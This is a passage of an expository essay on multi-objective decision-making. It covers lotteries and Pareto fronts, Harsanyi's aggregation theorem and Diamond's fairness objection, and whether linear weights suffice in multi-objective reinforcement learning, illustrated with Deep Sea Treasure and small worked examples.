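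A larger menu can narrow the range further. Suppose the fruit menu also includes (8, 3). This option has a higher product than C, 24 against 16, but the baker still takes C because its smaller amount is 4 rather than 3. Someone who takes C from this menu does not rank baskets by their product, and within the family her *r* must be below about −1.9. The product rule has no adjustable weights, so a single choice can rule it out.

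One choice still can't identify the family itself. A baker, a person with a weighted Chebyshev score and a person who picks at random could all take C. Only their choices from other menus could tell them apart, as a later section discusses.

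## Whether randomised choices restore the weights

The fruit menu has no option to take half of A and half of B, but a chooser can pick one of them at random. Flipping a fair coin gives 5 apples and 5 pears on average, which is more of both than C gives. If the chooser picks A with probability *q* and B otherwise, the expected amounts are 10*q* apples and 10(1 − *q*) pears, which both exceed C's 4 when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

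The same thing happens in every dent. A lottery's expected result is a mixture of its outcomes, so if the chooser can use any lottery, the expected amounts fill the whole convex hull. As we saw, an efficient outcome lacks supporting weights exactly when some mixture has more of every objective. Once lotteries provide the mixtures, such an outcome is no longer efficient in expected amounts, and every outcome that is still efficient has supporting weights. The coin therefore removes C from the front without giving it supporting weights.

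*A fungibility theorem* justifies its convexity condition by allowing randomised choices. Given two policies *p* and *q* for the rest of your life, you can draw lots today and follow *p* with probability *t* and *q* otherwise. This is also a policy, and its expected results are *t* times those of *p* plus (1 − *t*) times those of *q*, as the theorem requires.

The step works because Nisan defines each value of a policy as an expected value. He also assumes that when only one of your values is at stake, you want as much of it as possible in expectation. If apples are one of your values, a 50% chance of ten apples and otherwise none is then as good as five apples for certain.

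### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

The coin gives the baker ten apples or ten pears, but her tarts need both fruits, so she can't bake any either way. C gives her four tarts. A friend who cares instead about the smaller of the two average amounts would value the coin at 5 and C at 4.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for these two ways of judging a lottery. They call the total reward from one run of a policy its return, which here is a list with one number for each objective. If *x* is the return, *u* the utility function and E the average over chance, the two criteria are:

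- **Scalarised expected return (SER):** *u*(E[*x*]), the utility of the average return.
- **Expected scalarised return (ESR):** E[*u*(*x*)], the average utility of the returns.

The friend uses SER and the baker uses ESR. With other utility functions, the coin and C compare as follows:

| Utility function | C | Coin under SER | Coin under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 8 | 10 | 10 |
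| Smaller amount | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Product of the amounts | 16 | 25 | 0 |

The criteria agree in the first row because they are equal for any weighted sum, as Dornheim (2022) points out in *gTLO*. They can differ when the utility function is non-linear.

Under ESR, a lottery is worth the average of what its outcomes are worth, so it can never be better than the best of them. The baker therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin. She chooses C, although the coin offers more of both fruits in expectation. Her choice is rational because she ranks all lotteries completely and maximises expected utility. Her utility depends on tarts, which expected amounts of fruit predict poorly.

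Lotteries restore prices for the friend, at least on each menu. He chooses the coin, which gives (5, 5) on average, and a rate of one pear per apple supports that point. If B gave 20 pears instead of 10, he would select A with probability 2/3 and get about 6.7 of each fruit on average, which only a rate of two pears per apple supports. His tastes haven't changed, so the supporting price depends on the menu at least as much as on him.

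Hayes and colleagues recommend SER when the user's utility comes from the average over many runs of a policy, and ESR when it comes from single runs. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) gives traffic lights as an example for SER, because a control policy runs many times and has to route traffic consistently well. Its example for ESR is a search for a good neural network design, which is run only once.

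Repetition doesn't settle the choice of criterion, however, as Hayes and colleagues' example of a daily commute shows. Suppose a train takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 60 minutes on the others, while driving always takes 45. The train is faster on average, at 40 minutes, and suits someone whose employer lets early days make up for late ones. Someone who has 50 minutes to get to work and pays a fine whenever she is late should drive, even though she makes the same journey every day. (A later section considers averages over many decisions.)

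### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a weighted sum is the only possible way to combine the objectives. His argument is about the welfare of a group, so each objective is one person's welfare.

The theorem measures this on a scale built from lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the scale using the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. They assign a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7. On such a scale, the utility of a lottery is its expected utility.

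Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's own ranking satisfies them too.
3. The overall ranking respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

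It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the overall ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses two people, Ann and Bob. In a condensed version of the proof, *W*(*a*, *b*) is the overall utility when Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0.

Consider two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob *b*. Ann has the same chances in both, and so does Bob, so by unanimity the two flips are equally good overall:

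½*W*(*a*, *b*) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*).

Hence *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*). Now keep Bob at 0. Ann is indifferent between *a* for certain and a probability *a* of getting 1, so by unanimity *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and therefore

*W*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*,

where *w*₁ is *W*(1, 0) and *w*₂ is *W*(0, 1).

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof made the same assumption without stating it. They add that the theorem holds even without this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also mentions a mistake in the original proof, which led other writers to publish various new proofs.

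The theorem counts against C even if no lottery is available, because the chooser only has to rank lotteries, not take part in one. Suppose Ann gets the apples and Bob the pears, each person's utility is proportional to the amount of fruit, and C is better overall than either A or B. One of the axioms, independence, requires that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others never changes which of them is better. C must therefore also be better than a coin flip between A and B. But the flip gives Ann and Bob an expected 5 each, while C gives them 4 each, so the flip is better by unanimity, which is a contradiction.

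The baker and her friend each reject a different assumption of the theorem. Suppose we treat apples and pears as two people who each want as much as possible in expectation. Both prefer the coin flip between A and B to C, but the baker overrules them. The friend respects their preference but violates independence, because he values A and B at 0 each and the coin flip at 5.

The baker is hard to blame, since apples and pears have no interests for her to respect. Pitis (2023) nevertheless applies Harsanyi's theorem to the competing objectives of a single agent in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. But Hayes and colleagues criticise methods that treat each objective as an agent and settle the trade-off by voting or game theory, partly because one person's objectives may interact in non-linear ways, as apples and pears do in a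 tart.

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of unanimity lead to a rule that is close to a weighted sum. This makes the theorem more robust, but the baker's violation is not small, since she would prefer even a tenth of an apple and a tenth of a pear to the coin.

Pitis stresses that, where the theorem's conditions hold, the same weights apply in every situation, not just to one menu. He also shows that fixed weights cause trouble when the objectives discount the future differently. In his example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5, and work, worth 0.3. Each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. With equal weights, the best plan is to play today and work on every later day, for a total of 3.20, against 3.00 for always working. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same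 weights, so it puts off work again and ends up playing forever, for a total of 1.00. To stick to the original plan, it would have to change the relative weights of play and work from 1:1 today to 5:9 tomorrow.

### Fruit and utility

The argument against C relied on Ann's and Bob's utilities being proportional to the amount of fruit each receives. If each person's utility is instead the square root of that amount, both prefer C to the coin flip, and, as we saw, C maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

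Pitis makes the general point that if a non-linear function of the individual scores represents the overall ranking of lotteries, then either those scores or the overall score can't be expected-utility scales. A dent in a Pareto front plotted in apples and pears may therefore disappear when the front is plotted in utilities, even without randomised choices.

The economist Amartya Sen used a similar gap to argue that Harsanyi had not established utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, either two people have five units of well-being each, or one has ten and the other none. Well-being sums to ten in both cases, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities sum to about 4.5 for the equal split and 3.2 for the unequal one.

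Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" didn't refer to one definite quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to settle its meaning with lotteries. This is a plausible defence of Harsanyi's use of the word, but it doesn't apply to most engineering fronts. A bridge weighs a definite number of tonnes before anyone considers lotteries over bridges, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to think the designer's utility is proportional to that weight.

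### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the first of the three conditions. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with one donated kidney and two patients with equal need, expected benefit and waiting time. Giving the kidney to either patient is equally good, but many people think tossing a coin is better, because the patient who goes without will have had a fair chance.

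When two patients need the same kidney, no weighted sum can score a coin toss higher than both direct allocations. If the kidney has a utility of 1 for each patient and the weights are equal, giving it to either patient scores 1, and so does the coin toss. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) can't favour the coin toss either, whatever the utility function, because the two possible results are equally good and their average is no better. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, even very weak notions of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom.

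Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, work out what a chooser who shares Diamond's judgement should maximise. They keep unanimity and continuity but replace independence with two other conditions, the first of which follows from independence while the second conflicts with it:

- If two lotteries are equally good, choosing the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 is as good as the reverse, and similarly for other probabilities.
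- If two lotteries are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better for them, a fair coin flip between the two is strictly better than either.

They prove that the overall score must then be a quadratic function of the individual expected utilities, with indifference curves that bend towards the origin. One such function is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂. Giving the kidney to either patient scores 1, a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 scores about 1.22, and a fair coin scores 1.25.

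In Diamond's case, the patients' chances add up to 1, so the front is a straight line and every lottery on it is tied for best at equal weights. Those weights therefore support the fair coin, but they don't explain why anyone would prefer it to a biased coin or to no coin at all. Diamond's objection also doesn't give a reason to choose C, because someone who cares about fair chances has an extra reason to flip the coin between A and B.

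A different concern for equality does favour C. After the flip, either Ann or Bob has ten pieces of fruit and the other has none, whereas C leaves them with four each. Greaves mentions that people who think equality of well-being is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries. Such a person can choose C even if Ann and Bob both prefer the coin flip.

Diamond's view faces a problem after the coin toss. Suppose the first patient wins. If the patients still have equal claims, and tossing a coin is still better than simply handing over the kidney, the hospital should toss again, and so on without end. The philosopher John Broome's reply to Diamond avoids this by describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from never having had a chance. After the first toss, the second patient has had a fair chance, and another toss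 would add nothing. On this description, the preference for the coin is compatible with expected utility theory, and the weights are restored, with fairness as part of what they measure.

Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. Harsanyi's own answer in 1975, as Epstein and Segal report it, was that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies.

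### When a coin settles the matter

Randomising restores the weighted sum's ability to find every Pareto-optimal choice only if the chooser can use lotteries, the objectives measure what she ultimately values, and she values a chance of an outcome in proportion to its probability.

Lotteries are not always available. Robert, the hospital administrator, could save 96 lives on average, the number that prices promised him, by funding P alone with probability 1/5 and both P and Q with probability 4/5. The average cost is exactly $10 million, but four times out of five he would spend $11 million. If his budget is a strict limit, he can't run this lottery, and no lottery over packages he can afford saves more than 90 lives on average. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random. (Random actions in reinforcement learning have a section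 of their own.)

Even when randomising is possible, it doesn't help if the objectives leave out something that matters. Hayes and colleagues would not consider a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining all the water, however good its other results, because of the danger to the nearby town. Average water levels don't capture that danger. The baker can fix her problem by counting tarts, which leaves her with one objective and no exchange rate to find.

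Redrawing the axes doesn't always make value proportional to probability. It works for Ann and Bob with their square-root utilities, but Bradley and Stefánsson consider patients for whom a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a kidney. If each patient's chance is worth 0.6, tossing a coin between two patients is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. No change of scale can remove this discrepancy, because if a kidney is worth 1 and no kidney is worth 0, a 50% chance must be worth 0.5 under expected utility theory.

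A case that meets all three conditions could involve two towns, each with ten people who have a fatal disease. A health service can treat all ten patients in one town, or four patients in each town, chosen by lot. Treating four in each town gives every patient a 40% chance of survival, while tossing a coin to choose one town gives every patient a 50% chance. If the service cares only about each patient's chance of survival, and values that chance in proportion to its size, it should toss the coin. An official who still prefers to treat four in each town may be trying to avoid losing all ten patients in one place, which the patients' individual chances don't measure.

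## Whether linear weights are enough in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program can choose its actions at random, so it can always use lotteries. Researchers nevertheless believed for more than a decade that linear weights miss some efficient policies. A 2023 paper proved that linear weights miss none if the program may act at random, and the debate since then has been about how useful they are for choosing a policy.

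The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the program, or agent, is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a stochastic policy fixes a probability for each action. Either kind is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state. A reward *t* steps from now counts *γ*ᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor *γ* is below 1.

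With several objectives, each reward is a list of numbers. The value of a policy is then also a list, containing the expected discounted total of each objective. If the rewards at step *t* are *r*₁(*t*) and *r*₂(*t*), then

*w*₁ Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*₂(*t*) = Σ *γ*ᵗ(*w*₁*r*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*t*)).

Weighting the totals is therefore the same as weighting the rewards at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses this identity to turn the weighted problem into an ordinary decision process with a single reward, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

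With a non-linear score, the value of future rewards can depend on the rewards already earned. Standard algorithms ignore those earlier rewards because they rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the baker from earlier sections has three apples and can now collect either three pears or five more apples. She should take the pears and bake three tarts, but if she counts only future rewards, both options score zero because neither fruit makes a tart alone. With a weighted sum, her three apples would add the same amount to both options, so she could safely ignore them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the loss of this additivity as the reason classical methods can't handle non-linear scores.

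### Deep Sea Treasure

The belief that linear weights miss some Pareto-optimal outcomes goes back at least to *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008). According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023), researchers believed this because they thought the set of attainable values was non-convex, and linear weights can't select an outcome in a concave part of the Pareto front.

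Vamplew and colleagues also devised the field's best-known test problem, Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time until it reaches one of ten treasures. More valuable treasures lie further away. The two objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken, scored as −1 per step.

| Treasure | Steps | Steps on the line between the ends | Treasure, discounted | Steps, discounted |
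|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.62 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.97 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.83 | 5.70 |
| 16 | 9 | 3.2 | 6.89 | 6.13 |
| 24 | 13 | 4.4 | 6.78 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 14 | 8.2 | 12.71 | 7.71 |
| 74 | 17 | 11.7 | 13.71 | 8.33 |
| 124 | 19 | 19.0 | 18.61 | 8.65 |

(The last two columns use a discount factor of 0.9.)

Without discounting, all ten outcomes are efficient for a submarine that follows a fixed route. But each of the eight in the middle takes more steps than the straight line between the ends allows for the same treasure, so none of them has supporting weights. If *w* is the weight on treasure and 1 − *w* the weight on time, the two ends tie when

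*w* − (1 − *w*) = 124*w* − 19(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 18/141, or about 0.128. Below that weight the best choice is the treasure worth 1, and above it the treasure worth 124.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested what learning programs find in practice. They used two versions of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward that follows each action in each state. One version combined the objectives with linear weights, and the other used the Chebyshev score, which is the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. They trained both versions at 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps several undominated estimates for each action. The discount factor was 0.9, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

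| Method | Outcomes found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev score | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Linear weights found only the two ends of the Pareto front, as expected from its geometry. With discounting, the two ends score equally at a treasure weight of about 0.303, so four of the 11 weight settings should lead to the smallest treasure and seven to the largest.

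Shah and Jeewa count ten efficient outcomes and report that Pareto Q-learning missed one, the treasure worth 24, which has a discounted treasure of 6.78 and a discounted time of −7.46. At a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure worth 16 gives a discounted treasure of 6.89 in less time, so the missed outcome is not efficient and Pareto Q-learning found the whole front.

Hypervolume is the area of all combinations of treasure and time that are worse than at least one outcome found but better than a reference point, here no treasure and a time of −50. The nine efficient outcomes have a hypervolume of 801.84, which matches the figure Shah and Jeewa give for the true front. Linear weights reached 97% of it with only two outcomes, because the reference point is so far below every outcome that most of the area is easy to cover. A high hypervolume is therefore weak evidence that a method has found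 the middle of a front.

The Chebyshev score did worse than its theory suggests. Minimising it exactly at the same 11 weights selects five different outcomes, but learning with it found only three. Much of the failure therefore comes from the learning, which applies a non-linear score one step at a time. In a second test, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes in a building with four rooms, linear weights found 12 outcomes and the Chebyshev score only nine. Pareto Q-learning could not run there because there were too many states and actions for the tables it keeps.

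### Random actions remove the dent

The smallest treasure lies directly below the submarine's starting point, while the route to the largest can begin with a move to the right. Suppose the submarine moves down with probability 0.4 and otherwise heads for the largest treasure. On average it collects 74.8 in 11.8 steps, more treasure in less time than the outcomes worth 24, 50 and 74. If it moves down with probability 0.8, it averages 25.6 in 4.6 steps, which is better than the outcomes worth 3, 5, 8 and 16. A probability of 0.9 does better on average than the outcome worth 2.

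So if random actions are available and only averages matter, none of the eight middle outcomes is efficient. Lu and colleagues prove that in any decision process with finitely many states and actions and a common discount factor, the values of the stationary stochastic policies form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore has supporting weights.

Parts of this result were already known. Vamplew and colleagues had found that the attainable set is convex if the agent picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Feinberg and Shwartz proved convexity in 1995 for policies that may change over time. Lu and colleagues show that a stationary policy with random actions can reach the same values, so neither the initial random choice nor a changing policy is necessary.

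Their shorter proof uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. For a state *s* and an action *a*, the occupancy measure is

*x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) Σ *γ*ᵗ × (probability of being in *s* and taking *a* at step *t*).

The factor 1 − *γ* makes these frequencies add up to 1. The policy's value in any objective is the sum, over all states and actions, of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the reward for taking *a* in *s*, divided by 1 − *γ*.

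Suppose an agent starts in an apple orchard. Each day it can either pick one apple or spend the day walking to a pear orchard, where it will pick one pear a day forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Policy | Frequency of picking apples | Frequency of walking | Frequency of picking pears | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick apples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk on the first day | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
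| Average of the two rows | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.5 |

The question is whether a single stationary policy has the frequencies in the last row. The proof that it does has four steps:

1. The frequencies of any policy satisfy a balance equation for each state. The frequency of being in the state equals (1 − *γ*) times the probability of starting there, plus *γ* times the frequency of arriving from all states.
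2. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution.
3. Every non-negative solution belongs to some stationary policy. In each state, the policy takes an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total frequency.
4. Values are linear in the frequencies, so the new policy's value is the average of the two original values.

In the apple orchard, the frequencies of picking and walking are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent should walk with probability 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, each day. Walking with probability 1/2 would be a mistake, because the agent makes this choice every day until it leaves. At that rate it would get only about 0.9 apples, along with 8.2 pears.

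Grand-Clément shows that the attainable set is the convex hull of the values of the deterministic stationary policies. There are finitely many such policies, so the set is a convex polyhedron whose corners are values of deterministic policies. As we saw for such sets, every efficient policy is then optimal for some weighted sum with positive weights.

This shows that suitable weights exist for anyone who judges a policy by its average return. It doesn't apply to a salvage company that can make only one voyage and would be ruined if it returned with a treasure worth 1, because the company's utility depends on the return from that voyage.

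### Almost every weight selects a corner

Lu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a process that has two states and two actions. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of staying in its current state at each step, and the discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, the first action earns (1, 5) and the second (5, 1). In state 2, the first earns (10, 1) and the second (5, 2). Starting from state 1, the four deterministic policies have these values:

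| Policy | Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | First | Second | 4 | 8.5 |
| L | First | First | 6.5 | 8 |
| M | Second | First | 12.5 | 2 |
| N | Second | Second | 10 | 2.5 |

If the agent must use one of these four policies, all of them are efficient and N is unsupported. If the agent can also randomize its actions, N is no longer efficient. An agent that takes the second action in state 1 two thirds of the time and always takes the first action in state 2 gets 10.5 and 4, which is better than N in both objectives.

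The front now consists of two straight edges, from K to L and from L to M. Let *w* be the weight on the first objective and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. K is the best policy when *w* is below 1/6, L when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and M when it is above 1/2. Suppose a designer wants 9.5 on the first objective and 5 on the second, which the agent gets by tossing a fair coin in state 1 and taking the first action in state 2. This policy is optimal only at *w* = 1/2, where it ties with every other policy on the edge from L to M.

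The same happens in every process of this type, because its front is made of flat pieces. Almost all weights select a corner, and the few that make a whole edge or face optimal don't determine which point on it to choose. Lu and colleagues also point out that most learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, so they tend to return a corner even when the weights are exactly right.

To remedy this, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward in every objective. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This rounds off the front, so the best policy changes smoothly with the weights. In the example, with a bonus of 0.5 times the entropy, equal weights make the two actions in state 1 equally likely. Lowering *w* to 0.45 raises the probability of the first action there to about 69%, compared with 100%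 without the bonus.

The bonus also rewards randomness where it is useless. At *w* = 0.45 the agent still takes the second action in state 2 about 3% of the time, although the first is clearly better. Lu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robot tasks, where it scored higher than two earlier methods based on linear weights. On the hopping-robot task, a large bonus made training more stable but lowered the final score.

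Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, accept that linear weights reach every efficient stochastic policy but object that the weights give too little control. In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions, which earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every random mixture earns a total of 1, so equal weights leave all mixtures tied, and any other weights select one of the two actions. The Chebyshev score can select each mixture individually, for instance (0.6, 0.4) with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

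Qiu and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for this score and prove that, ignoring smaller factors, the experience it needs grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error we accept. Halving the error takes about four times as much experience. The algorithm works only for stochastic policies, and they leave efficient learning of deterministic ones as an open question.

Linear weights can also miss a policy in a stricter sense. Lu and colleagues consider a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states. Starting from state 1, it gets 8.25 and 5.25 on the two objectives, and some other policies do better on both. But no policy does at least as well on both objectives from both starting states and better on at least one of these four values. The coin-tossing policy is therefore efficient if we judge policies from all starting states at once.

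No single pair of weights makes a coin toss optimal in both states. In state 1, a coin toss is optimal only if the objectives have equal weight. In state 2, the first action earns 5 more of the first objective and 1 less of the second, so a coin toss is optimal only if the second objective has five times the weight of the first. Lu and colleagues prove that this extra group of policies disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. The starting state then has hardly any effect on the long-run total.

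### The right price and the wrong policy

A designer can set a floor on one objective and maximise the other instead of weighting them. Suppose the agent in the orchards must collect a discounted total of at least 5 apples, and should collect as many pears as possible. The best stationary policy is to walk with probability 1/11 each day, which gives 5 apples and 4.5 pears.

Now replace the floor with a price of *λ* pears per apple, as we did for the fruit menu. Each policy's score is

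pears + *λ*(apples − 5).

Always picking apples scores 5*λ*, and walking on the first day scores 9 − 5*λ*. The higher of the two is lowest at *λ* = 0.9, where both equal 4.5. The best policy also collects 4.5 pears, so there is no duality gap. On the original fruit menu the gap was 2, because no mixture of A and B was available.

The duality gap is zero in every constrained problem of this kind that has a solution. When the problem is written in terms of occupancy measures, its objective, minimum-value constraints and balance equations are all linear, so it is a linear programme. The best bound from Lagrange multipliers therefore equals the best attainable value.

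Knowing the right weight still does not solve the designer's problem. If an apple counts as 0.9 pears, every policy in the orchards scores 4.5, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted reward may return any of them. It may return the policy of walking on the first day, which collects no apples and breaks the requirement, or the policy of always picking apples, which collects no pears. At any other weight, it is certain to return one of these two policies.

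Algorithms often adjust the weight on apples during training, raising it when there are too few apples and lowering it when there are more than enough. If the agent responds with the best deterministic policy each time, it will swing between all apples and all pears. The average over many rounds can come close to 5 apples and 4.5 pears, but the policy from the last round is one of the extremes. To get the intended result, the designer has to average the occupancy measures and derive a policy from the average, or solve the linear programme directly.

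### Following the edges of the front

A front made of flat pieces can be awkward to explore with weights, but the pieces can also be computed directly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) do this for discounted problems in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* They prove that two deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. Exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence in the rewards or transition probabilities. In the two-state example, K and L differ only in state 2, and L and M differ only in state 1.

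The algorithm uses this fact to move from corner to corner:

1. Choose any positive weights and solve the weighted problem once, which gives an efficient deterministic policy.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that another of these policies dominates.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining values together with the current one, and keep the edges and faces at the current corner that some all-positive weights support.
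4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each new corner until there are none left.

With 8 states and 7 actions there are about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours. Li and colleagues tested problems with 5 and 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives, and found every face of the true front each time. These problems are tiny by modern reinforcement learning standards. The method also assumes that we know all the rewards and transition probabilities, and it has to visit every efficient corner, of which there may be a great many.

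With two objectives, we can draw the whole front by joining neighbouring corners with straight lines, but with three, the corners alone are not enough to draw it. Li and colleagues give an example of a front where one corner lies on an efficient edge but not on any efficient flat face, so their algorithm has to check edges separately.

Luo and Pappas extend the geometry from discounted total cost to average cost per step. They assume that, under any stationary policy, the process eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Along an edge of the front, the agent then needs to randomise in only one state, and they give an explicit formula for the probability.

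Knowing the front also makes non-linear scores easier to optimize. If a score always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same, its best policy lies on the front. Luo and Pappas prove that we can build such a policy from no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

Suppose someone ranks the average returns in the two-state example by their product. L scores 52 and M scores 25. The best point on the front is (7.25, 7.25), which scores about 52.6, and the agent reaches it by taking the second action in state 1 one time in eight. The linear weights that support this point are equal, but they also support every other point between L and M, so the preference for this one comes entirely from the curvature of the product score.

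### Objectives with different dynamics

In all these results, each action has the same effect on the state under every objective. Grand-Clément also considers the case where the transition probabilities differ between objectives. This happens when each objective is performance under a different theory of how the world works, as with Carlsmith's farmer, who did not know which of two farms he was on.

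In one of the examples, the agent has two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first world, action 1 earns a total of 1 and ends the task, while action 2 earns nothing and lets the agent try again. In the second world, action 2 earns a total of 4 and ends the task, while action 1 lets the agent try again.

A stationary agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets 2/3 in the first world and 8/3 in the second. An agent with memory can do better. If it tries action 1 and the task doesn't end, it must be in the second world, so it should switch to action 2. This plan gets 1 in the first world and 2 in the second. The opposite plan starts with action 2 and gets 1/2 and 4. Tossing a coin once to choose between the two plans gives an average of 3/4 and 3, which is better than the stationary coin toss in both worlds.

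The values of the stationary policies do not form a convex set here, although their front bulges outwards. If we include policies with memory, the attainable set is always convex, so every efficient policy has supporting weights. But the weights are no longer convenient, because the weighted problem is not an ordinary decision process. Grand-Clément reports that it is NP-hard even with only two worlds and equal weights, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

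### Policies that may not randomise

Random actions are often unwelcome outside medicine too. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) cites safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies. The original objection to linear weights still applies to deterministic policies. The eight middle treasures are unsupported, as is N in the two-state example.

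Memory can partly replace randomness. If the agent in the orchards must use a deterministic stationary policy, it can meet the floor of 5 apples only by always picking apples, which yields no pears. The dual bound is still 4.5 pears, so the duality gap is 4.5. An agent that counts the days can instead pick apples for seven days and then walk, which yields about 5.2 apples and 4.3 pears and reduces the gap to about 0.2. For this reason, Röpke and colleagues look for deterministic policies that may use memory. The front of such policies can still be non-convex, and they know of no earlier method that finds all of it in general decision processes.

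Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation breaks the search for the Pareto front into a series of problems. Each is to find an efficient policy that scores strictly higher than a reference point on every objective. If such a policy exists, the method adds it to the front and rules out everything that is worse than it on every objective or better than it on every objective. If none exists, the method rules out everything above the reference point on every objective.

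In the fruit menu example, the method first maximises each fruit separately, which gives A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10). Any other efficient outcome must therefore have between 0 and 10 of each fruit.

1. Ask for more than 0 apples and more than 0 pears. The answer is C = (4, 4). Two rectangles remain, one with up to 4 apples and between 4 and 10 pears, and the other with the fruits swapped.
2. Ask for more than 0 apples and more than 4 pears. There is no such option, which eliminates the first rectangle.
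3. Ask for more than 4 apples and more than 0 pears. There is no such option either, and the search is complete.

The corners of the remaining rectangles also limit how much an undiscovered outcome can differ from the nearest known one. This limit is 10 pieces of one fruit before the first question, 4 after the search finds C, and 0 at the end. Röpke and colleagues prove that the method reaches any chosen tolerance after finitely many questions, provided it can solve each problem correctly.

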